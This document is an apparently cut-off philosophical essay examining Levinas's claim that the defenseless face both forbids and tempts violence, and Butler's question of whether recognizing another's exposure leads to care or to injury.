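# The face as temptation to violence, and the recognition of vulnerability as an opening for exploitation

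## What Levinas means by the face and Butler by exposure

For the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995), the face is the way another person addresses me and places me under an obligation. He made it the starting point of ethics and held that its first meaning is the commandment not to kill. He also held that the face, because it is defenseless, tempts whoever stands before it to violence. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American philosopher Judith Butler took up both claims and asked why the prohibition and the temptation should occur together. The question also bears on the study of cruelty, on how people exploit and manipulate one another, and, more recently, on computer systems that can detect signs of distress in what a person writes.

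Levinas (1999), in *Alterity and Transcendence*, recalls having once written that another person's face, precarious and defenseless as it is, tempts me to kill and at the same time calls me to peace (p. 141). Butler (2004), in *Precarious Life*, quotes the sentence, finds it disarming, and asks why another person's precariousness would make me want to kill, and why it would do so at the very moment when it also demands peace (pp. 134–135). If Levinas is right, someone can really notice how easily another person can come to harm and still be cruel. A nurse, a swindler or a machine with a great gift for seeing human weakness would therefore not be safe to be around just because of that gift. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what he means by "face" and what Butler means by "exposure", since neither uses the word in quite its ordinary sense.

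Levinas grew up in a Jewish family in Kaunas, Lithuania. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* (2006), he went to Freiburg in 1928 to study with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which describes experience as people live it before any theory explains it. He also attended Martin Heidegger's seminar. In 1940 the Nazis captured Levinas, then a French officer, and imprisoned him in a labor camp. Nuns in Orléans hid his wife and daughter, but his family in Lithuania did not survive. The relevant works are *Totality and Infinity* (1961), the radio conversations *Ethics and Infinity* (1982) and the essay "Peace and Proximity" (1984), reprinted in *Alterity and Transcendence*.

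Butler wrote the five essays of *Precarious Life* after the September 11 attacks, as the United States responded with war. In the preface, Butler asks what people might make of grief "besides a cry for war" (p. xii). Butler makes the argument about vulnerability in two of the essays: "Violence, Mourning, Politics", which starts from loss and the body, and the title essay, which starts from Levinas.

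### The face and the countenance

Levinas uses "face" in a different sense from the everyday one. Burggraeve points out in *Violence and the Vulnerable Face of the Other* that people take the word to mean the countenance, meaning someone's features and expression and, by extension, their character, social position and past. Some professions depend on skill in reading a countenance. A doctor or therapist observes methodically, compares what she observes with the known pictures of illness, and arrives at a diagnosis from which she can plan treatment (p. 29). Even when she does this well, she has not yet reached what Levinas calls the face.

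Levinas put the contrast most simply in *Ethics and Infinity*. Ordinarily a person is a character in a context: a professor at the Sorbonne, a judge, somebody's son, everything in their passport, and the way they dress. Each description takes its meaning from its relation to something else. The face has meaning by itself, which Levinas expresses as "You are you" (p. 86).

In *Totality and Infinity* he goes further and writes that the face is "neither seen nor touched" (p. 194). He is writing about the other person rather than their physical features. Seeing or touching a thing makes it a content of my experience, which I can take in, compare with other things and classify, but another person always exceeds what I have taken in. Burggraeve insists that this holds in principle, since even a complete description of a person would not coincide with that person. This is a stronger claim than that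 there is always more to find out about someone, which is also true of a coastline. Levinas uses the term "the Other" for a person considered in this way, as someone my ideas and powers can never fully grasp.

So far the account is mostly negative, and Waldenfels, in *Levinas and the face of the other*, admits that Levinas's list of what the face is not grows "long and sometimes tiresome" (p. 67). The positive part concerns speech. Levinas often writes that the face speaks, by which he means that the other person addresses me before I have said anything about him. The fact that he addresses me matters more than his message. I can dispute everything a man tells me, but I cannot dispute that he has turned to me and spoken, and even walking off without a word is a response. Waldenfels also warns against looking for this Other behind the visible person, as if the body were a screen (p. 65). The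 distinction between a countenance, which I can read well or badly, and a face, which I can only answer, concerns two ways of relating to the same human being.

Levinas more than once illustrated what he means by the face with a scene of people seen from behind. In Vasily Grossman's novel *Life and Fate*, relatives of political prisoners stand in line at the Lubyanka in Moscow, hoping for news, and each sees only the back of the person in front. A woman waiting her turn discovers how much a back can express. People nearing the window stretch their necks in a particular way, their shoulder blades tense like springs, and their backs seem to shout, cry, and sob. Levinas comments, "Face as the extreme precariousness of the other" (p. 140). In a later interview he added that a bare arm sculpted by Rodin could mean as much. Butler observes that "face" has become a catachresis here, a word stretched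 to cover something that has no proper word, and that it finally names a sound of suffering that has not settled into language (pp. 133–134).

The woman in the line learns people's states of mind from the set of their shoulders, yet learning states of mind from a body is exactly what a countenance allows. A guard watching the same line could use the same shoulders to pick out who was closest to breaking. Whether someone has met a face must therefore depend on how the onlooker is affected, not on the visible signs. Levinas more or less grants this. He accepts that one can grasp another person's thoughts and inner life from gestures and words, by analogy with one's own, and use the result in a calculation or a policy, and that this is enough for everyday dealings (p. 128). He even thinks that a fair society needs such knowledge to treat people equally. But he objects to taking it for the whole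 of the relation. When I know someone only as a specimen of a class or a race, he writes, peace with that person turns into hatred (p. 139).

### Naked, and yet above me

Levinas calls the face naked and destitute. He means partly that the Other, as Other, has none of the titles and roles that belong to a countenance. Waldenfels speaks of an "essential poverty" that no change of fortune could remove (p. 71), so that a rich man's face is as naked as a beggar's. Levinas also means that the face is exposed to death. A person who faces me does so head-on, as if under threat at point-blank range, and Levinas wonders whether the idea of a straight line comes from this exposure (pp. 162–163). Burggraeve finds evidence of the face's poverty in the trouble people take to hide it by posing, dressing up and grooming (p. 31). The evidence is thin, since people also dress up because they enjoy it, but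 it illustrates the idea that a countenance is partly something a person puts on and that it protects them.

Yet this destitute person also stands above me. In one interview Levinas describes the face as "all weakness and all authority" (p. 105). The two can go together because the Other, as Levinas describes the encounter, can only ask, and lacks the means a policeman or an employer has to make me comply. Burggraeve uses Levinas's own phrase, an "unarmed authority", and concludes that the commandment against murder does not make murder impossible or even rare (p. 31).

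Levinas uses the word "height" to describe how this demand comes to me from outside, before I have agreed to anything. I cannot reduce it by pointing to what the other person owes me in return. He arrived at the idea partly through a disagreement with Martin Buber, whose *I and Thou* had described the bond between two people as reciprocal. For Levinas, generosity that counts on a return is already commerce (p. 101). The obligation therefore runs from me to the Other and does not entitle me to say what the Other owes me, which is why he insists on writing in the first person. Waldenfels adds that the asymmetry is double-sided (p. 69), since you are in the same position toward me, so it does not rank one person above another. Once a third person arrives, I have to answer to two people, who may have wronged each other, and I must compare them and judge. Levinas introduces courts, laws and the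 state at this point (pp. 101–103, 142–143).

### The striving to persist in being

The demand interrupts what Levinas calls the *conatus essendi*, Latin for the effort to be. He borrows the term from Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher who taught that each thing strives to persevere in its own being. As Levinas reads him, Spinoza makes this striving the beginning of all rights (p. 166). Levinas uses the term to describe how a self naturally carries on, looking after itself and seeing other people as a help or a hindrance.

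Burggraeve argues that this shapes how I perceive others. I look at another person to find out how to deal with him and how he might fit into my plans, as a means if possible, rather than to mirror him respectfully (p. 30). On this view, reading countenances serves self-interest from the start. The good doctor seems to refute this strong thesis. A defender could reply that the doctor's skill serves the patient because something other than the skill has already checked her self-interest.

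For Levinas, the encounter with the face checks my striving to persist. He liked to quote Pascal's remark that "my place in the sun" is where the usurpation of the whole world begins. By living where I live, I may be keeping someone else out (p. 164). Levinas concludes that I need reasons for living that make me worthy of it, and that my wish to go on existing does not supply them (p. 165). He does not conclude that anyone ought to die. Burggraeve compares the resulting unease to a scruple in the old literal sense, a pebble in the shoe that will not let its wearer stand still. On his reading, the doubt already belongs to human striving, and the meeting with the Other awakens it (pp. 32–33). Butler doubts that ethics can sidestep self-preservation as far as Levinas wants. But on Levinas's account, a being that strove to persist and had no such doubt could study a countenance in perfect detail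 and find nothing there to make it stop.

### Exposure, vulnerability and precariousness

Butler starts from the body, whereas Levinas starts from an address. Having a body means that others can look at it, touch it and injure it, and that we can use it to do the same to them (p. 26). Exposure is this openness of a body and a life to what others do, and nobody chooses it. An infant depends on people it is too young to know or judge, and their treatment of it may range from keeping it alive to killing it (p. 31). Butler places violence on that same range, as "a touch of the worst order" (p. 28), and describes it as always exploiting the primary tie that makes bodies depend on one another (p. 27).

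Vulnerability means being open to harm, and therefore also to help, from other people or from circumstance. Butler often uses "vulnerability" and "exposure" together without firmly distinguishing them, but the distinction is useful. A woman asleep on a night train is exposed to every passenger in the carriage. How vulnerable she is depends on who the passengers are, what she is carrying, and whether anyone would step in. A person can also be vulnerable without having been harmed. Butler argues that we cannot understand deprivation without first seeing the need that someone has thwarted. An abandoned newborn still depends on others for care, even though no one is there to give it (p. 31).

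Everyone is vulnerable in this basic sense, but not equally. Political arrangements shield some populations and leave others open to arbitrary violence, and Butler notes that an injury to certain lives is enough to mobilize armies while other deaths are barely mentioned (p. 32). If we forget that everyone is vulnerable, vulnerability looks like a defect of certain unlucky groups. But if we ignore how unequal it is, we are left with a truism about mortality, and nobody in particular has to answer for who gets hurt.

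Butler takes the word "precariousness" from Levinas, from the same page that discusses Grossman's line of backs. Levinas uses it there for the Other in front of me, whose death concerns me as if it were my business. Butler widens it to the dependence of every life on others who may sustain or destroy it, including people "I do not know and may never know" (p. xii). Butler's examples include Afghans killed by American bombs, whose names and stories the American press seldom carried. Butler calls this extension a "cultural transposition" of Levinas's philosophy (p. xviii), and moves from his account of an encounter to the question of which faces people can encounter through newspapers.

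Butler keeps one of Levinas's conditions, that to respond to a face I must be awake to the precariousness of the other person, which I cannot do by extrapolating from my own (p. 134). This fits poorly with the earlier essay in the same book, where Butler hopes that Americans, having been attacked, might learn to protect others from the violence they had suffered, and appeals to "a common human vulnerability" as the ground for doing so (p. 30). Reasoning from one's own vulnerability is more familiar and probably easier to teach. But an injured people that reasons this way may just as well conclude that it should strike first, which is roughly what Butler saw happening in Washington while writing the essays.

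## Why Levinas says the other person is the only being one can wish to kill

In *Totality and Infinity*, the English translation of his 1961 book, Levinas (1969) writes, "The Other is the sole being I can wish to kill" (p. 198). He must mean "kill" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, since people also wish to kill wasps and rats, and he mentions hunting and the extermination of animals on the same page. By "can" he means only that a wish of this kind could have no other object, not that everyone who sees a face wants to destroy it.

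### Partial and total negation

The argument depends on the word "negation", which comes from the neo-Hegelian language that Peperzak's *A Commentary on "Philosophy and the Idea of the Infinite"* describes as the common idiom of Parisian intellectuals in the 1950s (p. 45). In this idiom, to negate a thing is to deny its independence, which can be done in many ways without destroying it.

Levinas's first premise is that our ordinary dealings with things negate them only in part. Someone who saws a plank into shelves takes away its independence but keeps it as her own. Bread disappears when it is eaten, but it becomes nourishment for the eater. Knowing a thing also negates it in part, because to know it is to get a hold on it. In each case, Levinas writes, the grasp that contests the thing's independence preserves it "for me" (p. 198). He then extends the premise to cases where nothing survives.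 The destruction of things, the hunt and the extermination of living beings all belong to labor, because they have a purpose and answer a need. Whether a negation is partial therefore does not depend on how much of the object is left. A farmer who burns all the thistles in a field still negates them only in part, because she does it for the sake of her barley.

The second premise is that only murder aims at total negation, meaning that the murderer wants the other person not to exist. "To kill is not to dominate but to annihilate," Levinas writes, and he adds that the killer gives up on comprehension altogether. A slaveholder, by contrast, needs his slave alive to serve him, and understanding the slave helps him keep control.

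The third premise is that only a being that escapes my powers can be the object of such a wish. Levinas states this in one sentence without giving a reason. Presumably, the reason is roughly that if I could take a thing over completely, everything it is could become mine, and destroying it would only be disposing of my own property. Wishing that something simply not exist makes sense when part of it would stay out of my reach however much of it I controlled.

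The fourth premise is that only the other person is such a being. I can lock a man up, feed him or starve him, and learn his habits well enough to predict his day, but he can still refuse me, if only inwardly. Levinas contrasts this with the hardness of a rock and the remoteness of a star (pp. 197–198). Those are beyond me because my powers are weak, and a better drill or rocket would help. The face challenges what he calls my "ability for power". I have all the strength I need, but the face calls into question whether I may use it.

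The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends most on the fourth, which has the least support. A leopard also resists possession and has a will that nobody can fully predict. Levinas therefore cannot rely on unpredictability alone. He relies on speech, since the face "speaks to me" (p. 198). On his argument, destroying a creature that cannot address me is not murder. He asserts this about animals without arguing for it.

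### Ethical resistance

Levinas himself raises the difficulty that the Other infinitely exceeds my powers and yet is easy to kill. He calls murder the most banal incident of human history. The man who can sovereignly say no to me dies because a blade or a bullet has touched the auricles or ventricles of his heart. As a part of the world, he is a "quasi-nothing" (p. 199).

The other person may fight back, and Levinas says he then opposes me less by being stronger than by being unpredictable. But Levinas is mainly concerned with a resistance that would exist even if the other person never fought back. He calls it ethical resistance, "the resistance of what has no resistance". Its content is the commandment not to murder, and it comes from the Other's defenseless eyes. If it were a real force, I would perceive it and measure it against my own, and we would simply be in a struggle. Peperzak finds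 the same thought in the 1957 essay from which the book grew. An Other who started a fight with me would become one more force among opposing forces, whereas his "no" takes the form of a weakness that forbids me to go on (p. 64).

When Levinas writes of the "impossibility" of murder, he means that ethics rules it out, though people can still commit it. Later in *Totality and Infinity*, he writes that the prohibition is not the same as plain impossibility and even presupposes the possibility it forbids (pp. 232–233). There would be no reason to forbid something no one could do. In the same sentence, he revises this to say that the prohibition dwells in the possibility rather than presupposing it, because it looks at me from the very eyes I want to extinguish. He compares it to the eye that looks at Cain in the tomb, an image from Victor Hugo's poem "La Conscience", in which the first murderer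 has himself walled up underground to escape an eye that follows him, but finds it there too.

The argument about negation helps explain how a prohibition can be part of a temptation. I can wish to negate the man totally because he is somebody in his own right, who addresses me and whom I cannot make mine. The same fact puts me under an obligation to him. If I could really stop seeing him that way, I would lose sight of the prohibition, but I would also no longer have a victim, only an obstacle to remove. Blasphemy is similar, since cursing a god is an empty gesture for someone who thinks no god exists.

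It follows that murder fails to achieve its own aim. Levinas had already drawn this conclusion in "Is Ontology Fundamental?", first published in 1951 and included in *Entre Nous* (1998), a collection of essays and interviews. He argues there that at the moment when my power to kill succeeds, the other has escaped (p. 9). The killer wanted to get the better of someone who could refuse him, and he is left with a corpse, which can neither refuse nor give in. The victim has still lost his life, whether or not the killer's project made sense.

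Levinas also claims that war presupposes peace (*Totality and Infinity*, p. 199), meaning that two people can fight only because each has already met the other as someone. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida attacked this claim in his essay "Violence and Metaphysics". *I'm a Pacifist*, an article on Levinas's idea of peace, reports his objection that no description of a peaceful relation with the Other can escape language, and that language is itself violent. Presumably this is because a word such as "neighbor" or "stranger" already classifies someone. The best reply is in the essay of 1951, where Levinas argues that when I speak to a person, I name him and call to him at the same time (p. 7). My words may classify him, but they also address him, and he can answer. This shows that addressing someone differs from classifying him, but not that it is free of violence, since a guard who barks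 an order at a prisoner is addressing him too.

### How the remark changed between 1951 and 1984

In a 1951 essay, ten years before *Totality and Infinity*, Levinas wrote that the other person is the only being one can wish to kill. He was arguing against Heidegger, for whom we encounter any being by understanding it within the openness of being in general. Levinas replies that this may be true of things, but such understanding puts them in my power, which makes it a partial negation and a kind of violence. I can understand a person through his history, surroundings and habits, but I miss the person himself, so I can deny him only totally, by murder (*Entre Nous*, p. 9). The temptation to kill arises where understanding fails. Levinas already discusses nakedness in this essay, but as the source of the face's resistance (p. 10). He ends with questions he has not yet answered, including what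 conditions make murder both tempting and impossible (p. 11).

*Totality and Infinity* (1961) extends the argument from understanding to power in general, and introduces the sword, the heart and the defenseless eyes. Levinas associates the eyes with the prohibition on murder, writing that resistance to murder "gleams" in them and that the infinite rises "firm and absolute" from their depths (pp. 199–200). The eyes have the same role in *Difficult Freedom*, his collection of essays on Judaism. Meir, in *Athens and Jerusalem in Levinas's Difficult Freedom*, reports that the eyes, as the most exposed part of the body, are unprotected and yet resist possession. At this stage, the Other's exposure explains why murder is easy and helps explain why it is wrong, but the Other's independence, not their exposure, explains why anyone would want to commit it.

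By 1982 Levinas has rearranged the argument. In *Ethics and Infinity* he describes the face as exposed and threatened, as if it invited an act of violence (p. 86). In an interview from about the same time, reprinted in *Entre Nous*, he infers from the face's exposure to death that there is "thus, in some way" an "incitement to murder" in it (p. 104). He also describes the temptation more broadly, as one to go to the extreme and neglect the other completely. He broadens the commandment correspondingly, so that it now means I may not let the other die alone.

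In a sentence from "Peace and Proximity" (1984) that Butler found disarming, Levinas recalls having tied the temptation to kill to the other's defenselessness. This matches what he said in the interviews, but it would be a poor account of *Totality and Infinity* (1961), where the being I could wish to kill is the one that "exceeds my powers infinitely".

The two versions differ on whether seeing another person's weakness tempts someone to violence. In the 1961 version, it plays no part in the temptation. That fits a man who kills his wife because she is leaving and he cannot bear that she has a will he does not control. In the 1984 version, seeing weakness is nearly the whole of the temptation, as when a gang beats a drunk in a doorway because he is lying there and nobody will stop them.

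The later version also lacks an argument. Defenselessness explains why murder is possible, but not why it is tempting. A china cup is defenseless too, and hardly anyone longs to smash it. One might connect the two versions through a line on page 199 of the older book, which says that the same Other who can sovereignly refuse me is exposed to the point of the sword. The temptation would then lie in the disproportion between the Other's independence, which I can never overcome, and the Other's body, which I can stop with one blow. On this reading, defenselessness tempts me only because it belongs to someone who is beyond me. This is probably the best way to reconcile the texts, though Levinas never spells it out.

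### Burggraeve's explanation

Burggraeve offers a different explanation, starting from the interviews rather than the argument about negation. He looks for the missing motive in the self that strives to persist in its being. He writes that the appearance of the face as a countenance invites this self to reduce the other person to that countenance (p. 30). For him, the visible side of the face must offer something to get hold of, and the person looking must do so out of self-interest, so a being without projects of its own would not feel the invitation.

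For Burggraeve, the temptation to murder is the attraction I feel to reducing the other to his naked countenance. At the moment I feel it, I also realize that I must not do what I am able to do (p. 31). This makes killing a very broad notion, since the commandment forbids me to treat anyone as nothing more than what I can see of him. Levinas gave some support to the stress on self-interest. In an interview that appears in My Jewish Learning's *Responsibility in the Face of the Other*, he calls ethics "against nature" and opposes it to the struggle to be.

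This account persuasively explains why people reduce one another to types and functions, but it explains murder less well. A self-interested self that has learned how to use someone has every reason to keep him alive, and using him is what Levinas called partial negation. Burggraeve tries to close this gap by arguing that many selves, each trying to be the center of the same world, are bound to collide (p. 37), and that the murderer removes the other because he is "too much" in the way (p. 38). But removing an obstacle answers a need, and by Levinas's 1961 standard a killing that answers a need belongs with labor. Burggraeve then describes murder as a struggle for omnipotence, in which the self wants to be everything and therefore wants the other to be nothing. That does amount to total negation, but the motive is now that the other exists at all, rather than that he lies open and is easy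 to take. This is much closer to the older version.

*Terror of the Ethical*, a critical essay on Levinas, traces the temptation to a different source, which Levinas called the "there is". This is bare, anonymous existence, which a sleepless person may sense in a dark room where nothing in particular is present. According to the essay, this anonymity seduces the self into desecrating and eliminating the face. It also fills the ethical relation itself with the terror of endless giving, which raises the question of whether such a relation is good. The charge is serious, because a demand without limit could well make someone wish to be rid of whoever makes it. One reply is in *Totality and Infinity*, where Levinas insists that the appeal of the face promotes my freedom and does not limit it (p. 200). Another is in the interview in *Entre Nous*, where he admits that my responsibility would indeed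 have no limit if there were no order of justice (p. 105). The second reply is stronger, because in it Levinas grants the danger and explains that it is contained by the presence of other people, who also have claims on me.

### Hunters, hired killers, soldiers and haters

Levinas wrote in 1951 that I can kill a man the way I hunt, fell trees or slaughter animals, and I will have reached my goal, but I will have taken the man as an element of the world and will not have looked him in the face (*Entre Nous*, p. 9). People who hunt animals pose little difficulty for his claim. Even a hunter who has no use for the meat may want the trophy, and a head on the wall literally preserves the animal "for me". A person who wants nothing from the animal except its death is a harder case. Captain Ahab, in *Moby-Dick*, does not care about the white whale's oil. But he believes that the whale, or something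 behind it, acts out of malice, and his first mate thinks it madness to take revenge on a dumb brute. Ahab seems to have to turn the whale into someone before he can hate it in this way, which supports Levinas's claim.

The contract killer is a more serious problem for the argument. He kills for a fee, perhaps without any feeling about the victim, and nobody doubts that he commits murder. Yet his killing has a purpose and answers a need, which is how Levinas defined labor. One could reply that total negation lies in the act and not in the motive, so that whoever shoots a man for money still annihilates him. But then the hunter also annihilates the deer. If only the first killing is murder, the difference must lie entirely in who the victim is, so the second premise adds nothing and the argument depends entirely on the fourth. Levinas comes close to granting this when he observes that the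 Other is not approached face to face across the gold that buys him or the steel that kills him (*Totality and Infinity*, pp. 228–229).

Levinas makes this claim while discussing commerce and war, and adds that "war is waged against a mass". A gunner who fires at map coordinates never meets the people he kills. He may not wish for anyone in particular to die, and may even dread having to kill, as Levinas thinks Jacob did before meeting Esau. The claim is about whom one can wish to kill, so it can still be true if some killers have no such wish. But it leaves out a large share of the killing in modern wars. The prohibition on killing still applies to the gunner. Levinas told an interviewer that, in a certain sense, all the others are present in the face of the person before me (*Entre Nous*, p. 106), so the gunner has obligations to people he will never see.

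Someone who kills out of hatred fits Levinas's claim best, because he does not need his victim for anything and objects to the person himself. Burggraeve, however, distinguishes hatred from murder on the ground that hatred often wants its victim alive and aware of what is happening to him (p. 39). The pure case would be a hatred that wants the other never to have existed, which may be much rarer than murder.

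In the same interview, someone asked Levinas whether an executioner has a face. He replied that the one who threatens my neighbor calls for violence and "no longer has a Face" (*Entre Nous*, p. 105). This is alarming because most people who organize massacres say that their victims threaten their neighbors. Levinas immediately qualifies his answer by speaking of justice and the defense of others, not of threats to himself. Two pages later, he holds himself responsible for the other even when the other commits crimes. The most consistent reading, though it departs slightly from his words, is that a just defense may override what the face demands but never abolishes that demand.

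### A claim about killers or about murder

Several of these cases are counterexamples if Levinas was describing the minds of killers, but they are much less of a problem if he was describing what murder means. His method suggests the second reading, since his phenomenology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, sets empirical assumptions aside. On this reading, a survey showing that few people feel murderous when they look at a stranger would not refute his claim. He would be saying that a wish counts as a wish to murder only if it is directed at someone one cannot possess.

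If Levinas's claim is true by definition, no killing can count against it, because one can say that any killing that doesn't fit was not murder in the relevant sense. But the claim can still be informative. It is also true by definition that a cheat depends on the rules he breaks, and people learn something about cheating from that. Levinas's claim implies that murder and dehumanization are in tension, since a man who really saw his victims as vermin would be exterminating them rather than murdering them.

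This result is uncomfortable because it makes the most thorough dehumanizer the least of a murderer. Levinas wrote in 1951 that every attitude toward a human being contains a greeting, even if it is the refusal of a greeting (Levinas, p. 7). If he is right, nobody simply meets a person as vermin. Someone who seems to do so has refused to look, and he is responsible for that refusal. This answer preserves the moral judgment but weakens the theory somewhat. In the theory, a man who kills as one hunts has not looked his victim in the face, but according to this answer he had to turn away from the face to kill that way.

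*The philosopher's fear of alterity*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, argues that the face is an interpretation belonging to one historical culture, the one that came out of monotheism, and is therefore not open to everyone. If so, Levinas has described what murder means only to people shaped by that culture. Levinas rejected this limit, saying that ethics is not an invention of the white race and that he did not think any human group could take exception to the ideal of putting the other first (*Entre Nous*, p. 109). This is a statement of faith in people rather than an argument. A stronger defense would be that an idea's origin does not settle how widely it holds, and that the reasoning about partial and total negation uses no scripture. The objection has more force against the prohibition on murder, whose wording Levinas takes directly from the Ten Commandments.

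Reading the remark as a claim about meaning fits the texts of 1951 and 1961, in which Levinas works out what sort of being one could wish to kill, but not the sentence of 1984. There, "temptation" refers to a pull that someone feels, and a definition of murder cannot make defenselessness attractive to anyone. The claim that defenselessness tempts people to violence as well as forbidding it is a claim about people, and it has to be tested against how they behave when they see that someone is at their mercy.

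## Butler's question: does exposure call for care or invite injury?

Butler starts from the later Levinas's claim that another person's defenselessness tempts me to kill, but has trouble believing in the temptation. Butler asks why the sight of the backs in Grossman's line at the Lubyanka would give anyone "a lust for violence" (*Precarious Life*, p. 136). Pity or embarrassment seems likelier. The answer matters because Butler hoped that Americans who noticed how easily people come to harm would be slower to go to war. That hope is risky if noticing it makes some people want to do harm.

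### Jacob and Esau

The first answer Butler tries comes from Levinas's reading of a story in Genesis. Jacob cheats his brother Esau of their father's blessing and flees. Years later, on his way home, he hears that Esau is coming to meet him with four hundred men, and he is "greatly afraid and anxious". In "Peace and Proximity", Levinas takes up a comment by Rashi, the medieval French scholar, that Jacob was afraid of his own death and anxious that he might have to kill (*Precarious Life*, p. 136).

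Esau looks as if he will kill Jacob, and Jacob understandably wants to defend himself. This suggests that the other person may tempt me to violence because he threatens me, but it doesn't explain whether his vulnerability would. Esau at the head of four hundred men has little in common with a woman waiting for news of a prisoner. In *Judith Butler and the Belligerent Subject*, the Italian philosopher Adriana Cavarero (2011) calls the story an anomaly in Levinas for this reason. Levinas describes the face as naked and helpless, and she finds it easier to picture as a victim's than as a warrior's.

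The example still partly works, because Esau is also mortal. Jacob might want to strike first because a single thrust would stop Esau. His motive is fear, and Esau's vulnerability gives him the means to act on it. This probably explains a great deal of killing, especially in wars, but it doesn't explain why a gang beats a drunk in a doorway, since nobody is afraid of the drunk.

Butler is more interested in what Jacob does with his fear of being killed and his anxiety about killing. He could get rid of the fear by killing Esau, though he would then have to deal with four hundred men and everyone who cared about them. He could get rid of the anxiety by finding a justification. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might tell him that many people would be better off, and a deontologist, who judges by duties and rights, might appeal to the worth of his own life (p. 137). On the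 reading Butler proposes, Levinas wants him to do neither. Jacob's fear of suffering violence conflicts with his fear of inflicting it, much as the two brothers are in conflict, and nonviolence consists in sustaining this inner conflict so that no outward one begins.

This convincingly describes someone holding back, but it gives no reason to expect that the anxiety will prevail. The end of the story helps a little. Jacob sends presents ahead and divides his people into two camps in case of an attack. When the brothers meet, Esau runs up and embraces him. Jacob lived to find out that he could make peace because he had not struck first.

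Cavarero's deeper worry is that Levinas's ethics cannot easily support this reading. If nonviolence is a war inside someone who already wants to kill, then violence comes first and the peaceful person is a kind of warrior, fighting himself. The difficulty is clear with an infant. Nobody fears that a baby will kill him, so of Jacob's two feelings only the anxiety about doing harm could remain, with no opposing fear. Yet babies are about as exposed as human beings get, so an account of how exposure affects people ought to cover them.

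### What Butler will not accept from Levinas

Butler also objects to Levinas directly, reading him as presuming that the desire to kill is primary in human beings and that ethics comes afterward to restrain it (p. 137). A psychoanalyst would expect such restraint to make people cruel to themselves, because they turn their aggression against their own aggressive wishes. Freud called the part of the mind that does this the super-ego. Butler finds a reply in Levinas, namely that self-punishment is still a preoccupation with oneself, whereas the face comes from outside and draws one out of it (p. 138). Even so, Butler thinks it easy to read Levinas as "an elevated masochist" (p. 140).

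The charge of masochism is connected with self-preservation, which Levinas denies is a good enough reason to kill. Butler calls the result an extreme, perhaps an absolute, pacifism (p. 136), and counters it with Spinoza's point that anyone who wants to live rightly must first want to live (p. 140). A nurse who starves herself for her patients will soon be unable to nurse them. And if somebody attacks a person I love, it is far from obvious that I may refuse to kill in her defense, even if I have renounced killing in my own. Levinas relied on justice and the state for such cases. Butler cites Derrida's warning that whoever tries to respond to every Other will end up in "radical irresponsibility" (p. 140).

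These objections mostly concern how much another person's exposure can demand of me. In the earlier essay, "Violence, Mourning, Politics", Butler had instead asked what exposure makes possible.

### The same openness

An infant is the clearest example of Butler's claim that violence exploits our dependence on one another. It has to attach itself to someone to survive, and it attaches itself to whoever is there, even if that person is violent (p. 45). This need lets a good parent comfort a child, but it also keeps a child attached to a parent who beats him.

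For this reason Butler does not want to abolish vulnerability. A person who pretends that nothing affects her, or who deadens herself so that the next blow will matter less, also loses what other people could have given her. Butler asks for a world that protects bodily vulnerability without eradicating it (p. 42).

In *Horrorism*, first published in Italian in 2007, Cavarero treats wounding and caring as the two poles of vulnerability, and a vulnerable body is always open to both. She distinguishes being vulnerable, which lasts all our lives, from being helpless, which depends on circumstances. A soldier with a rifle is vulnerable, but becomes helpless only when someone disarms him and ties his hands. An infant is both. Cavarero (2014) contrasts the upright, self-sufficient warrior, who sees the vulnerable person as someone to kill, with the mother, who bends toward the infant in her arms.

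The figures of the warrior and the mother usefully correct Levinas's account of temptation, because they treat care and murder as equally possible responses to exposure. But each figure has already decided how to respond. Medea was a mother, close enough to her children to embrace or stab them, and their helplessness did not determine which she did.

In 2004 Butler was inclined to think that attention to vulnerability would help decide whether exposure led to care or injury. Mindfulness of vulnerability "can become the basis" of nonmilitary solutions, while a fantasy of mastery that denies vulnerability feeds war (p. 29). Even then, Butler saw no guarantee that anyone would perceive and recognize a vulnerability, which must happen before it can play any part in an ethical encounter (p. 43). On this account, the danger lay mostly in failing to recognize vulnerability.

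### The concession in *Frames of War*

Five years later, in *Frames of War*, Butler (2009) also finds danger in seeing others' vulnerability. Butler first writes that the precarity of life (in this book, usually exposure that politics makes worse for some people) imposes an obligation on us. But Butler concedes in the same paragraph that someone who apprehends a life as precarious may not resolve to protect it, and that seeing other people's physical vulnerability may even be what "incites the desire to destroy them" (p. 2).

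Butler uses "apprehend" to mean something looser than judging, which can include sensing or registering something without yet having a concept for it (p. 5). The concession therefore covers more than the detached observer who classifies people, since someone could vividly feel how easily another person can be injured and want to injure them.

Butler credits this thought to Hegel and the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein, "in their different ways", but does not spell it out on that page. Hegel's version is very different from Klein's.

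Hegel's best-known treatment of recognition is the struggle between lord and bondsman in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people meet, and each wants the other to recognize him as free. To prove that he values freedom above mere life, each risks his own life and tries to take the other's. But a dead man cannot recognize anyone, so the winner gains something only if the loser, fearing death, gives in and serves him. Butler keeps the outline of this account without the duel. Each body finds itself threatened by others who are themselves precarious, and from this "forms of domination follow" (p. 31). Jacob is in the same position, since he has a motive for violence because Esau can hurt him and a means because he can hurt Esau.

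Yet Butler also takes a reason for restraint from Hegel. Because you and I can each destroy and be destroyed by the other, we are bound together, and I am not free to destroy you (p. 43). Butler does not mean only that you might hit back, but where you can't, it is hard to say what the bond amounts to in practice. A pilot is as mortal as the people in a village below him, but he can destroy them and they cannot reach him, so only one side has the power that was supposed to bind both.

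Klein, as Butler presents her, begins with our dependence on other people. We love them and also rage against them, and we feel guilty because we fear that our rage will destroy someone we cannot live without (pp. 45–46). The pattern returns in mourning, when we keep the dead person alive in our minds and go on reproaching him, partly for having left (p. 173). This explains why people are cruel to those they need, such as a man who hits the wife he is terrified of losing, but it fits the gang in the doorway less well.

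Klein's account also runs in the wrong direction for the sentence on page 2, because the baby is the helpless one and it rages at someone on whom its life depends. Klein can explain how my vulnerability to you turns into aggression against you, but she does much less to explain why *your* vulnerability would provoke me, which is what Butler asked of Levinas.

The best explanation for that comes late in *Frames of War*, and Butler does not attribute it to either of them. Some people, and some states, cannot bear the thought that they can be injured, so they injure somebody else and take the injury as proof that the weakness was always the other's (p. 178). This makes some sense of the gang. While they are kicking the drunk, he is the only one who can be hurt. On this view, weakness attracts violence when it reminds the onlooker of a weakness he refuses to admit in himself. Whether many violent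 people are like this is a question for psychology, and Butler offers no evidence that they are.

### Whether guilt can do the work of care

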